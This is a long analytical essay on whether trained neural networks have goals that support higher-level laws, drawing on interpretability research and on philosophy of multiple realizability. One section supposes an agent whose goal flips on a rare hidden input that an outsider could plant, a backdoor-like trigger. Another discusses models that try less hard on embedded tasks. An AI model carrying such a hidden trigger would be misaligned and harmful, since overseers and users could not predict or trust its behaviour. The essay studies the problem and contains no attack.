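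Some networks seem to look ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how one network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The network's training included no planning algorithm, yet it stores future moves in particular channels. It extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a plan fails, it removes the last few steps so that an alternative can emerge. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar evidence that a Sokoban agent develops several plans in parallel and appears to evaluate them.

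Some critics expect training to favor search more generally because search can be specified compactly. On one account, networks generalize because training favors solutions that take little information to specify. A single search procedure could take less information than a separate heuristic for every situation. To use invented numbers, if each heuristic takes 50 units of information, heuristics for 100 kinds of situation take 5,000 units and heuristics for 1,000 kinds take 50,000. If a search procedure together with its goal takes 10,100 units, it takes more information than the heuristics in the first case and less in the second. Nobody has real figures. Defenders of the argument concede that they can't yet define general-purpose search rigorously, and skeptics suspect that training may be biased against it.

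### A goal without a slot

Multiple realizability suggests a position between realism and reductionism. If having a goal means acting in ways that keep tending toward a certain outcome as circumstances change, then a slot with an engine would be one realizer of the goal, and a tangle of heuristics could be another. Carlsmith calls these "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness and regards them as the ends of a spectrum, with humans probably somewhere in the middle. People can reason through an unfamiliar task, but a bond trader who has learned the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, even if those rules would fail in a different market.

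On this view, a network can have a goal, and a law about that goal can be true, even if no part of the network stores the goal. Whether the law is true depends on whether the heuristics keep working toward the same outcome in new situations. A law about the maze network, whose goals vary with context, would also have to specify the contexts.

Messy goals also make a goal-level law harder to test, because a researcher may not be able to vary an agent's goal while holding its abilities fixed. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob wants to donate his wages to animal-welfare charities, whereas Fred loves the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him hesitate. That compassion affects both what Bob wants and how well he can do the job, so changing one would change the other.

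### Performance compared with ability

Researchers therefore need some way to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

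Here E[R] is the model's average score, E[R₀] is the average score from choosing actions at random, and E[R*] is the best average an agent with the same relevant abilities could achieve. A GD of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair has an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. To find E[R*], the researchers separately ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, record its errors, and simulate the towers that an agent with those errors would build. If these simulated towers average 17.2 cm and the model's own towers average 16.1 cm, GD is 1.1/2.2,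 or 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. None was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of the blocks when estimating their heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

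The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which also included dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building them despite distractions. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait, although all the tasks involved blocks. Unlike loss, GD accounts for differences in competence, but it measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A low score could mean that the model is also pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, but GD doesn't identify what. The method also assumes that models try harder on the small tasks used to measure ability than on the larger ones.

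### Decoding what the agent believes

Suppose a model goes left when the prompt tells it to reach a square on the right. It may have a different goal, or it may have the prompted goal and a false belief about where the square is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that these explanations are harder to tell apart in language models than in animals. Observers can usually assume that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, but they are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

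*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* offers a partial solution by estimating the beliefs from the model's activations. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through grids between 7 and 15 squares wide toward a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

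The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the activations. A nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The maps were blurry, but even in the largest grids, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map. Among the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right according to that map, which suggests that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is weakened by the fact that one or two of the four directions are usually optimal, so even a random move would often fit the map. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was only 37.4%. The moves also fitted the real grid better than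 the decoded one. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also made it easier for any move to count as right.

Another probe decoded the model's planned moves. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned about the problem, and 41.5% of the time before. At best, it predicted all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning, while guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

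Some of the behavior looked more like a heuristic. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A law that mentioned only the goal in the prompt would not account for this behavior.

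It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes decode. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, one of which is that it typically helps to produce the system's output. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer where the probes had read the map, the model's choice of moves did not change. It changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about the grid, but not that this information guides its moves.

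### Consistent failures and scattered ones

If an AI fails because it has a stable but unintended goal, its failures should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by running each model many times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error due to variance *error-incoherence*. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias. If it instead answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average is still 4, but all of it comes from variance.

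In the frontier models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, this share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, though their accuracy was similar. In one family of models, larger versions failed more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally consistent or less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are less likely to come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal and more likely to resemble industrial accidents.

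This is evidence against a stable wrong goal but compatible with a stable right one, since an archer whose arrows scatter around the bullseye is still aiming at it. When Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. They interpret this as the networks learning the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions.

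A stable wrong goal could also produce some variance. If a model always aimed to avoid the right answer to a multiple-choice question and picked randomly among the three wrong ones, a third of its squared error would be variance. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate where such a mismatch exists.

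### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective, and that such a measure shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. If a mouse runs toward some cheese, does it want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Someone can always add another detail to the description and ask whether the mouse's goal includes it. A defender can answer as with the frog, by changing the cheese and watching what the mouse does. Experiments can't settle every detail, but they can still measure something objective, as a thermometer does even if it is accurate only to the nearest degree.

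Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that researchers can't expect to read goals from a network's internals, because goals are multiply realizable. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the raw weights to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. They grant that the classifier's limitations might explain the result. The experiment is weak evidence in any case. Someone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it examples of both and seeing which it sorted correctly, so the difference was real even though the classifier missed it. Multiple realizability was also Fodor's reason for stating laws at the higher level.

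Rajcic and Søgaard's broader point relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we attribute beliefs and goals to a system by adopting a stance from which its behavior makes sense. They infer that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that objective measurement is therefore impossible. But in *True Believers*, Dennett fully accepts neither the view that having a belief is an internal matter of fact, like having a virus, nor the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. As quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he thought that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" even though people can discern it only from a particular point of view.

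In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A chair's center of gravity is not one of its parts, but it helps predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. A defender of goal-level laws can likewise test whether "this agent's goal is to go right" helps predict what the agent does. People choose which goals to consider and which levels to test the agent on, but the agent's moves then determine how well each goal predicts them.

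Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. One assumption is that an agent's goals and choices don't depend on other agents' decisions. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so an observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do. This calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Measures that work for one agent in a grid may therefore be impractical when many agents respond to one another.

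## The conditions a network would have to meet

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure a network's goals, there might be no laws about them. The arguments so far suggest seven conditions for a goal-level law:

1. Testers can identify the goal independently of the behavior that the law is meant to predict.
2. The goal has realizers that differ in ways that count.
3. Given the goal, beliefs and abilities, the realizer adds nothing to the prediction.
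4. Changing the goal by different lower-level routes changes behavior in the same way.
5. Findings from some realizers and situations carry over to unexamined ones.
6. There is an account of why the lower-level details drop out.
7. The law comes with a stated range of situations where it holds.

A network can meet these conditions for one kind of behavior and not for another. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, gives the example of the European robin. Evolutionary biology can explain the robin's migration without the underlying physics, but explaining how it navigates requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, an agent's direction of travel might follow a law about its goal while the timing of its jumps depends on its circuits.

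### Identifying the goal

The first condition answers the worry that goal-level laws are circular. Block discusses a parallel case, the property of being a substance that makes people sleep. Such substances cause sleep by definition. Finding that they also cause cancer would be a real discovery, but if every sample tested were secobarbital, we could not infer that diazepam causes cancer too, because it works differently. A law about goals could likewise be true only by definition, or it could fail for networks that work differently from those tested.

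Testers can get independent evidence of an agent's goal without looking inside the network, so this condition can be met even if goals are only patterns in behavior. They can work out the goal from the agent's behavior in some levels, write it down, and predict what the agent will do in levels of a different kind. They fail the condition if they revise the goal whenever the agent surprises them, because then no result could count against the law.

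### Why goals need beliefs and abilities

An agent's goal alone doesn't predict its behavior, because almost any behavior fits almost any goal, given suitable beliefs and abilities. An agent that wants the coin will go left or right depending on where it believes the coin is, and it may not get there if it can't jump over the pit in between.

The third condition therefore has to cover all three. Let A be the behavior, B the agent's goal, beliefs and abilities, and b the realizer. Robertson's version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance then requires that

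P(A | B and b) = P(A | B)

The probability doesn't have to be 1 for the equation to hold. If chance alone decides which of two words a language model writes next, nobody can predict the word, but the equation can still hold exactly.

Beliefs and abilities make this hard to test. Suppose an agent always goes to the side where it believes the coin is, and a probe reads that belief correctly 80% of the time. Testers who rely on the probe will predict 80% of the agent's choices between left and right. If they also use the rest of the activations, they might predict every choice. The realizer then seems to improve accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though the law is true and the gain only corrects the probe's errors.

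The opposite mistake is to infer the belief from the move. If testers conclude that the agent thought the coin was on the left because it went left, the law can never fail. Testers could also count everything they can decode from the activations as a "belief", but then the realizer adds nothing only because the description already includes it. So they need to identify beliefs and abilities independently too, for example by measuring abilities on separate tasks, as Everitt and colleagues did with blocks. If the activations still improve the predictions however well testers measure beliefs and abilities, the network doesn't meet the condition.

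Fodor would reject the strict version, because he expected special-science laws to have exceptions that the lower level explains. Robertson also accepts an approximate version. One of her examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally at a steady speed. Anyone who knows where a glider is can predict where it will be later without tracking individual cells, unless debris hits it.

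### Different circuits and different interventions

Fodor's case for autonomous sciences depends on the second condition, that the realizers really differ. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro do not require this. They doubt that multiple realization is common, and they hold that having many sciences is justified as long as each provides causal explanations, which they understand in terms of difference-making.

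It seems that a law about coin-seeking networks could be true even if they all used the same circuit. But the evidence then couldn't show whether the law would still hold if the circuit changed. To show that a goal fails the condition of being produced by different mechanisms in different networks, researchers would have to find the same mechanism in every network with that goal, ignoring trivial differences such as swapped neurons.

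The fourth condition is that giving a network a goal must have the same effect on its behavior however it is done. This follows from the idea that a goal is a cause if intervening on it changes behavior. Woodward notes that an intervention can be ambiguous, meaning that it has no single effect. If someone changes a target from scarlet to "some other color", a pigeon that pecks at red things will peck if the new color is crimson but not if it is cyan. Giving an agent the goal of getting the coin would be ambiguous in the same way if the result depended on the method. Researchers might retrain the agent with coins in random places, or edit the activations that encode its target. If the retrained agent turns back for a coin behind it and the edited one doesn't, despite having the same beliefs and abilities, the goal fails the condition.

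On Woodward's minimal account of causation, a goal could fail this test and still be a cause, since it is enough that one possible intervention on the goal would change the effect. A law needs more because it predicts what would happen if the goal were different, regardless of how it came to be different.

### Carrying over, and knowing why

The fifth condition, which hardly anyone would deny, is that the properties in a law be projectible. Kim contrasts laws with statements like "All the coins in my pockets are copper", which anyone can verify by checking every coin. He doubts whether mental properties are projectible outside a single structure type.

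Researchers can check whether a law carries over by fitting it to agents with two mechanisms and testing it on agents with a third, or by fitting it to bright levels and testing it on dark ones. If its accuracy drops sharply, it hasn't carried over. On Block's view, they would have to repeat this test for each kind of behavior.

Fodor would not require an explanation of why the details of the mechanism don't matter, since he accepted large-scale regularities without one. Kim considers the lack of an explanation the central problem, because without a reason why different mechanisms produce the same regularity, we have little basis for expecting the next one to produce it.

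Fodor is right that a law can be true, and well supported, before anyone can explain it. But an explanation helps to show where the law will stop holding. In the passage on critical exponents that Batterman quotes, Fisher wanted theorists to explain why most details don't matter and "subject to what provisos". An account of why the random seed doesn't affect an agent's direction should likewise identify the changes that would make the seed matter. The lack of such an account is a gap in theory that nobody could observe in a network. Experiments can show that an account is wrong, though, if the law fails after a change that was supposed to be irrelevant.

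### Where the law stops

The seventh condition is meant to answer the complaint that "other things being equal" can excuse any failure. Robertson puts the exceptions into the background conditions. Water boils at 100°C, for instance, but not on top of Everest. If some people had a gene that protected them from the cancers smoking causes, a law about smoking could exclude them and hold exactly for everyone else. Scientists can't always list the exceptions, and Robertson thinks that how hard they should try depends on what they want the law for. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is accurate enough for a football but not for GPS.

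For networks, testers should be able to tell whether a new level is in the range before they run the agent, so the range can't be defined as wherever the agent pursues its goal.

The range may also have to include the mix of mechanisms, because the probability in a law can depend on it, as in Sober's cigarette example. Rosas and colleagues distinguish between groupings of states that follow simple rules wherever the system starts and groupings that do so only from particular starting conditions. A law about a family of networks that is accurate only for a certain mix of mechanisms is like the second kind.

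### One network, a family, or all of them

How much of the list a law needs depends on its scope:

| Condition | One network | A family | Every network with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent identification | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a method that works for any design |
| 2. Realizers that differ | No | No | Yes, to show that the law isn't about one circuit |
| 3. Realizer adds nothing | Across situations | Also across members | Also across designs |
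| 4. Routes agree | Only if the law covers changes of goal | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Findings carry over | To new situations | Also to new members | Also to new designs |
| 6. Account of why details drop out | Helpful | Sampling can partly replace it | Yes |
| 7. Stated range | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random sampling can partly replace an explanation when a law covers only one family of networks. If testers train 500 agents with random seeds and all of them obey a law in some set of levels, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of agents from that setup would break it there, even if they don't know why the agents agree. But this result doesn't extend to other kinds of level or other training setups, and nobody can draw a random sample of all networks, because most of them don't exist yet. Testers can therefore support a law about one family for a while without answering Kim's challenge, but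 a law about all networks depends on an answer.

### A search program and its imitation

Someone could write a program to play a simple game on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. One line of the program would set the coin as the target. The rest would read the map, search for a shortest route and take the first step.

This program can meet all seven conditions:

- Testers can read the goal from the code, although they should check that the symbol named there really stands for the coin.
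- A second version could search backward from the coin instead of forward from the character, which is a different mechanism for the same goal.
- Given the target and the map, further details of the code don't help to predict the length of the route. They do matter when two routes are equally short, so the law should predict only that the program takes one of the shortest.
- Editing the target line has the same effect as overwriting the target in the computer's memory while the program runs.
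- The law carries over to levels that nobody has tried, and there is a proof of why: any correct search finds a route of the same minimum length.
- The range is every level that has a route to the coin and a map that the program reads correctly.

So goal-level laws are possible for at least some machines. This machine was an easy case because a programmer kept the goal separate from the search, and trained networks may not have that separation.

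Suppose the coin is always in the right-hand column during training. With 100 places for the character and 10 for the coin, there are 1,000 situations. Someone runs the program in each one and records its move in a table. A second machine just looks up the current situation and makes the move listed there.

In those 1,000 situations, the table and the program behave identically. Testers could infer the table's "goal" from its moves in half of them and correctly predict its moves in the other half. The predictions would succeed because a search program filled in the table, so their success is better evidence of how the table was made than of what it computes.

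In another 9,000 situations, the coin is in a different column, and the program heads for it every time. What the table does depends entirely on how somebody dealt with the blanks. It might stand still or go right by default, and the table's goal, beliefs and abilities don't help testers predict which, so it fails the third and fifth conditions. If testers narrow the range to the 1,000 listed situations, the law is true, but only in the way the statement about the copper coins is.

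The table also fails the fourth condition, because changing one entry changes only one move, whereas changing one line of the program changes its behavior everywhere. Someone could refill the whole table from a program with a new target, but rewriting half of the entries by hand would leave a machine that seeks the coin in some places and something else in others.

A complete table with 10,000 entries would match the program in every situation. A law about what the table does with its present goal would hold in all of them, even though the table doesn't search for anything. Only laws about changing the goal would still fail.

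But complete tables soon become impractical. If 20 of the squares may or may not contain a wall, there are about a million layouts and the table needs about 10 billion entries, while the program can stay the same length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even with the most efficient encoding, a table grows with the number of entries. Pollett (2022) writes in notes for a university course that the key challenge of AI is to get rational behavior from a fairly small program instead of a vast table.

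Researchers call the wider issue the agent-structure problem. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents, usually including some kind of search. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* looks for conditions under which they must, but does not prove a theorem. A theorem giving such conditions could supply part of the account needed to answer Kim's challenge, by showing what networks with the same agent-like behavior must share.

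### The coin agents

The CoinRun agents meet some of the conditions. Their behaviour in Langosco and colleagues' moved-coin levels suggested a goal that also fitted what they did at the permeable wall, which is a reasonable case of independent identification. Findings also held across seeds within the training setup.

The third condition is still in doubt. When Armstrong and colleagues' agent got stuck to the left of some monsters, a defender of the law could attribute this to the agent's limited abilities, but only after the fact. A better test would measure how often the agent gets past each kind of obstacle in ordinary levels, then predict where it will get stuck when the coin has moved. If the activations still improved that prediction, the law would be leaving out something relevant to the agent's behavior.

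The experiments compared the agents' behavior, not their circuits, so they don't show whether the realizers differed. Researchers changed the goal only by training on different levels, and nobody has explained why the agents settled on going right when getting the coin fitted the reward equally well. The evidence supports a law about one family of networks over a modest range, with exceptions that nobody has mapped, but not a law about every network whose goal is to go right.

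### A goal that changes on a rare input

Suppose an agent heads right in every level except those with a small blue mark in one corner, where it heads left. The mark appears in one level in 100,000. If testers run the agent on 10,000 random levels, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the mark. To have a 95% chance, they would need about 300,000 levels.

If testers say the agent's goal is to go right in all levels, the law fails the third condition, because the signal that detects the mark predicts the turn to the left and the stated goal doesn't. If they exclude levels with the mark, the law can be exact again. Described this way, the original mistake concerned the seventh condition, because the testers had stated the law's range too broadly.

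They could also say that the agent's goal is to go right unless there is a mark, and otherwise to go left. This restores the law without narrowing its range. But an agent with thousands of such clauses in its goal would be hard to tell apart from a lookup table, and the clauses for familiar inputs would not predict what it does on a new one.

Whether testers know about the mark matters more than which description they choose. Fodor could leave exceptions to the lower-level science because it can explain them after they happen, but these testers would have to find the mark, or the circuit that detects it, beforehand. Even if the exception has little effect on the agent's average score, it matters a great deal if somebody else can add the mark to any level they like.

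## One learned rule, several mechanisms: studies of many trained networks

The CoinRun experiments left open whether one goal had several realizers. Other researchers have trained many networks on a single task and examined their internal mechanisms. These networks learn rules rather than goals, since a network that classifies strings of brackets isn't trying to bring anything about. But the studies can show whether networks with different mechanisms follow the same rule on unfamiliar inputs, and a law about goals would require the same kind of consistency.

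### Four ways for networks to be alike

Many interpretability researchers have worked from a *universality hypothesis*, the claim that independently trained networks learn similar features, circuits or algorithms. This is nearly the opposite of universality in physics, in which systems made of different parts behave alike. If the interpretability hypothesis held in every detail, networks that behaved alike would have the same circuits, and Fodor's argument wouldn't apply to them.

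Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four things the hypothesis could mean:

- *Functional* universality: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- *Algorithmic* universality: they compute those outputs by the same steps.
- *Representational* universality: their internal states contain the same information, such as how far into a text they are.
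- *Implementation* universality: individual parts, such as neurons, do the same job in each network.

All four are matters of degree. A goal-level law needs only the functional kind, across the situations that the law covers.

To test for the implementation kind, Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 medium, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one version, they found the neurons in the others whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million pieces of text. They then subtracted the correlation expected from random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, just over 1%, had a correlation more than 0.5 above that baseline. In a smaller GPT-2, about 4% did. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the networks shared an architecture and training data, which should have made matches easier to find. The neurons that matched usually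 had a clear role, such as responding when the previous piece of text contained a comma.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, reading from the left.

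| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes |
|)) | False | False | Yes |
|)( | True | False | No |

Like moving the coin, testing networks on the third kind of string shows which rule they learned. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, and the researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings of the third kind. A network that rejects all of these follows the nesting rule, and one that accepts them all follows the counting rule.

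When Li and colleagues mapped the networks by how similar their answers were, they found a cluster for each rule and an unexpected third cluster. The 18 networks in the third cluster accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. None of them used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would often have failed. The researchers suspect the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

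They take the clusters as evidence that following a rule is all or nothing, but the results are less clear-cut. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every unfamiliar string, 28 rejected at least 90%, and only three rejected them all. By the researchers' measure, 53% settled during training into rejecting either at most 20% of these strings or at least 80%. If the 18 shortcut networks are also counted as settled, about 40% still had not settled on any of the three rules.

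The number of layers strongly influenced which rule a network learned. Networks with one layer never learned to nest, those with two usually leaned toward nesting, and those with three varied enormously. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, favored counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two. Chance also mattered, since changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, often shifted the share of strings a network rejected by 10 percentage points or more, and in the extreme case by over 90.

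To look for mechanisms, the researchers examined the networks' attention heads. They recorded how much weight each head gave to each bracket when the network reached the end of a string. Some heads separated the *violations*, positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, from all other positions. There were two main types:

- Violation-detecting heads give more weight to the violations.
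- Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation. Otherwise they give more weight to the other brackets.

Among networks with heads that tracked violations on familiar strings, 81% had the sign-matching type, 9% had the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. Either type was a good sign that a network had learned the nesting rule. Of the deeper networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings had no such head, so they must have used some other mechanism.

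The researchers then made every head weight all earlier positions equally, which removes these patterns. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less closely. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more closely, so those heads had been working against the rule even though they predicted it. The researchers found this contrast when they sorted heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, removing either type tended to weaken nesting, perhaps because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favoring violations on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

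A part of a network can therefore be good evidence of a rule without helping to carry it out. Such evidence is enough to identify the rule independently of the behavior it predicts, but not to control the network. Identifying a rule this way is the first of the seven conditions for a goal-level law.

The researchers also compared ways of predicting which held-out networks would follow the nesting rule. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5:

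| Information used | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Someone who has already seen many networks from the same settings does best by looking at the settings. For a new combination of settings, they are almost useless, but the network's internals still help.

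Even networks trained with the same depth and weight decay can learn different rules. Six of the nine combinations of these settings produced networks both inside and outside the nesting cluster. Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question starts with "Does", but a network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front starts with "Doesn't". In training, the first auxiliary was always the right one to move. The 79 networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, yet some learned the grammatical rule and others learned to move the first auxiliary. The presence of attention heads that picked out the main verb again predicted that a network had learned the grammatical rule, though removing those heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

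The bracket study is the best evidence so far that a rule can be a higher-level kind with several realizers. Networks with violation-detecting heads, sign-matching heads or neither could all reject the same strings. This evidence covers only the networks that converged on a rule, and only one kind of unfamiliar string. Networks with different mechanisms might still classify much longer strings differently.

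### When a network loses a part

Equalizing the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may contain backup circuits. If so, a single network could realize the same rule in more than one way.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had reported something similar in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how strongly each later layer pushed toward the model's original answer. In one example they disabled layer 18, and layer 20 pushed much harder than before. This compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. It occurred even though the model was trained without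 dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would encourage backups.

Some AI safety researchers argue from such *self-repair* that explaining a network by breaking it into causal parts will have limited use for safety. If a network can produce the same behavior by another route when one is blocked, they reason, the behavior doesn't belong to particular layers. They call this the multiple realizability of neural computations. Self-repair also creates the problem of backup causes that List and Menzies set aside.

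But some self-repair may not involve a second route. Before a language model produces its output, it rescales the sum of its components' contributions to a standard size, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that, on average across many layers, this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. The rest was too noisy to summarize in one number.

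Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler explanation for much of this apparent repair. Suppose a main component adds 10 points to the right answer and a second component responds to it by subtracting 3, for a total of 7. If a researcher removes the main component, the second has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the total falls to 0 rather than −3. The network seems to have repaired 3 points of damage, but the way the second component responds to its input hasn't changed.

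To test this, they varied the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 leaves the main signal alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. They predicted that another component's contribution E would follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is the strength of the response. A backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights with a negative γ. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

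If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much apparent self-repair is one mechanism with opposing parts, so it is weaker evidence for multiple realization. They tested only true-or-false judgments and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, so real backup mechanisms may still exist elsewhere. They found the opposing parts by intervening on the models, which also counts against the broad conclusion about causal explanation.

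A researcher who removes a part and sees no change still can't infer that the part does nothing. In the bracket networks, equalizing attention had an effect on familiar strings that was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effect on unfamiliar ones. A network may perform well on familiar inputs with a part damaged, yet depend heavily on that part for unfamiliar ones.

### Clocks, pizzas and the level of description

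A long-running dispute about modular addition shows that mechanisms are hard to count. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, so with 12 hours, 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this. It placed the numbers around circles and added their angles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this algorithm to a large family of related tasks, including combining two shuffles of five objects. They reported that networks consistently learned the algorithm, but that networks trained from different seeds learned different sets of the circuits it allows. They called this evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, and against *strong universality*, in which similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits.

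Other studies soon cast doubt even on the shared algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a second team found different circuits in networks trained on the shuffling task under the same conditions. A third team found two kinds of circuit for modular addition, the *clock* and the *pizza*, sometimes within one network.

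Both circuits begin by placing the two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour face, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. The clock adds the angles to get 120°, which is 4. The pizza takes the point midway between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 60°, half the angle of the answer. The distance of this midpoint from the center, as a fraction of the radius, is

|cos((α − β)/2)|

where α and β are the two angles. For 1 and 3 it is 0.87. For 1 and 6 it is only 0.26, because they are nearly opposite each other. On a single circle, then, a pizza has a weaker signal for some sums than for others, while a clock does not.

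McCracken and colleagues argue that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

The networks do this approximately. They use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one circle. A wrong answer may be near the right one on some circles but is usually far from it on others, so only the right answer scores well on all of them.

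The researchers also prove how many circles are enough if a network picks them at random. For numbers up to n, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ times the number of circles, with probability at least ρ, if the number of circles m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

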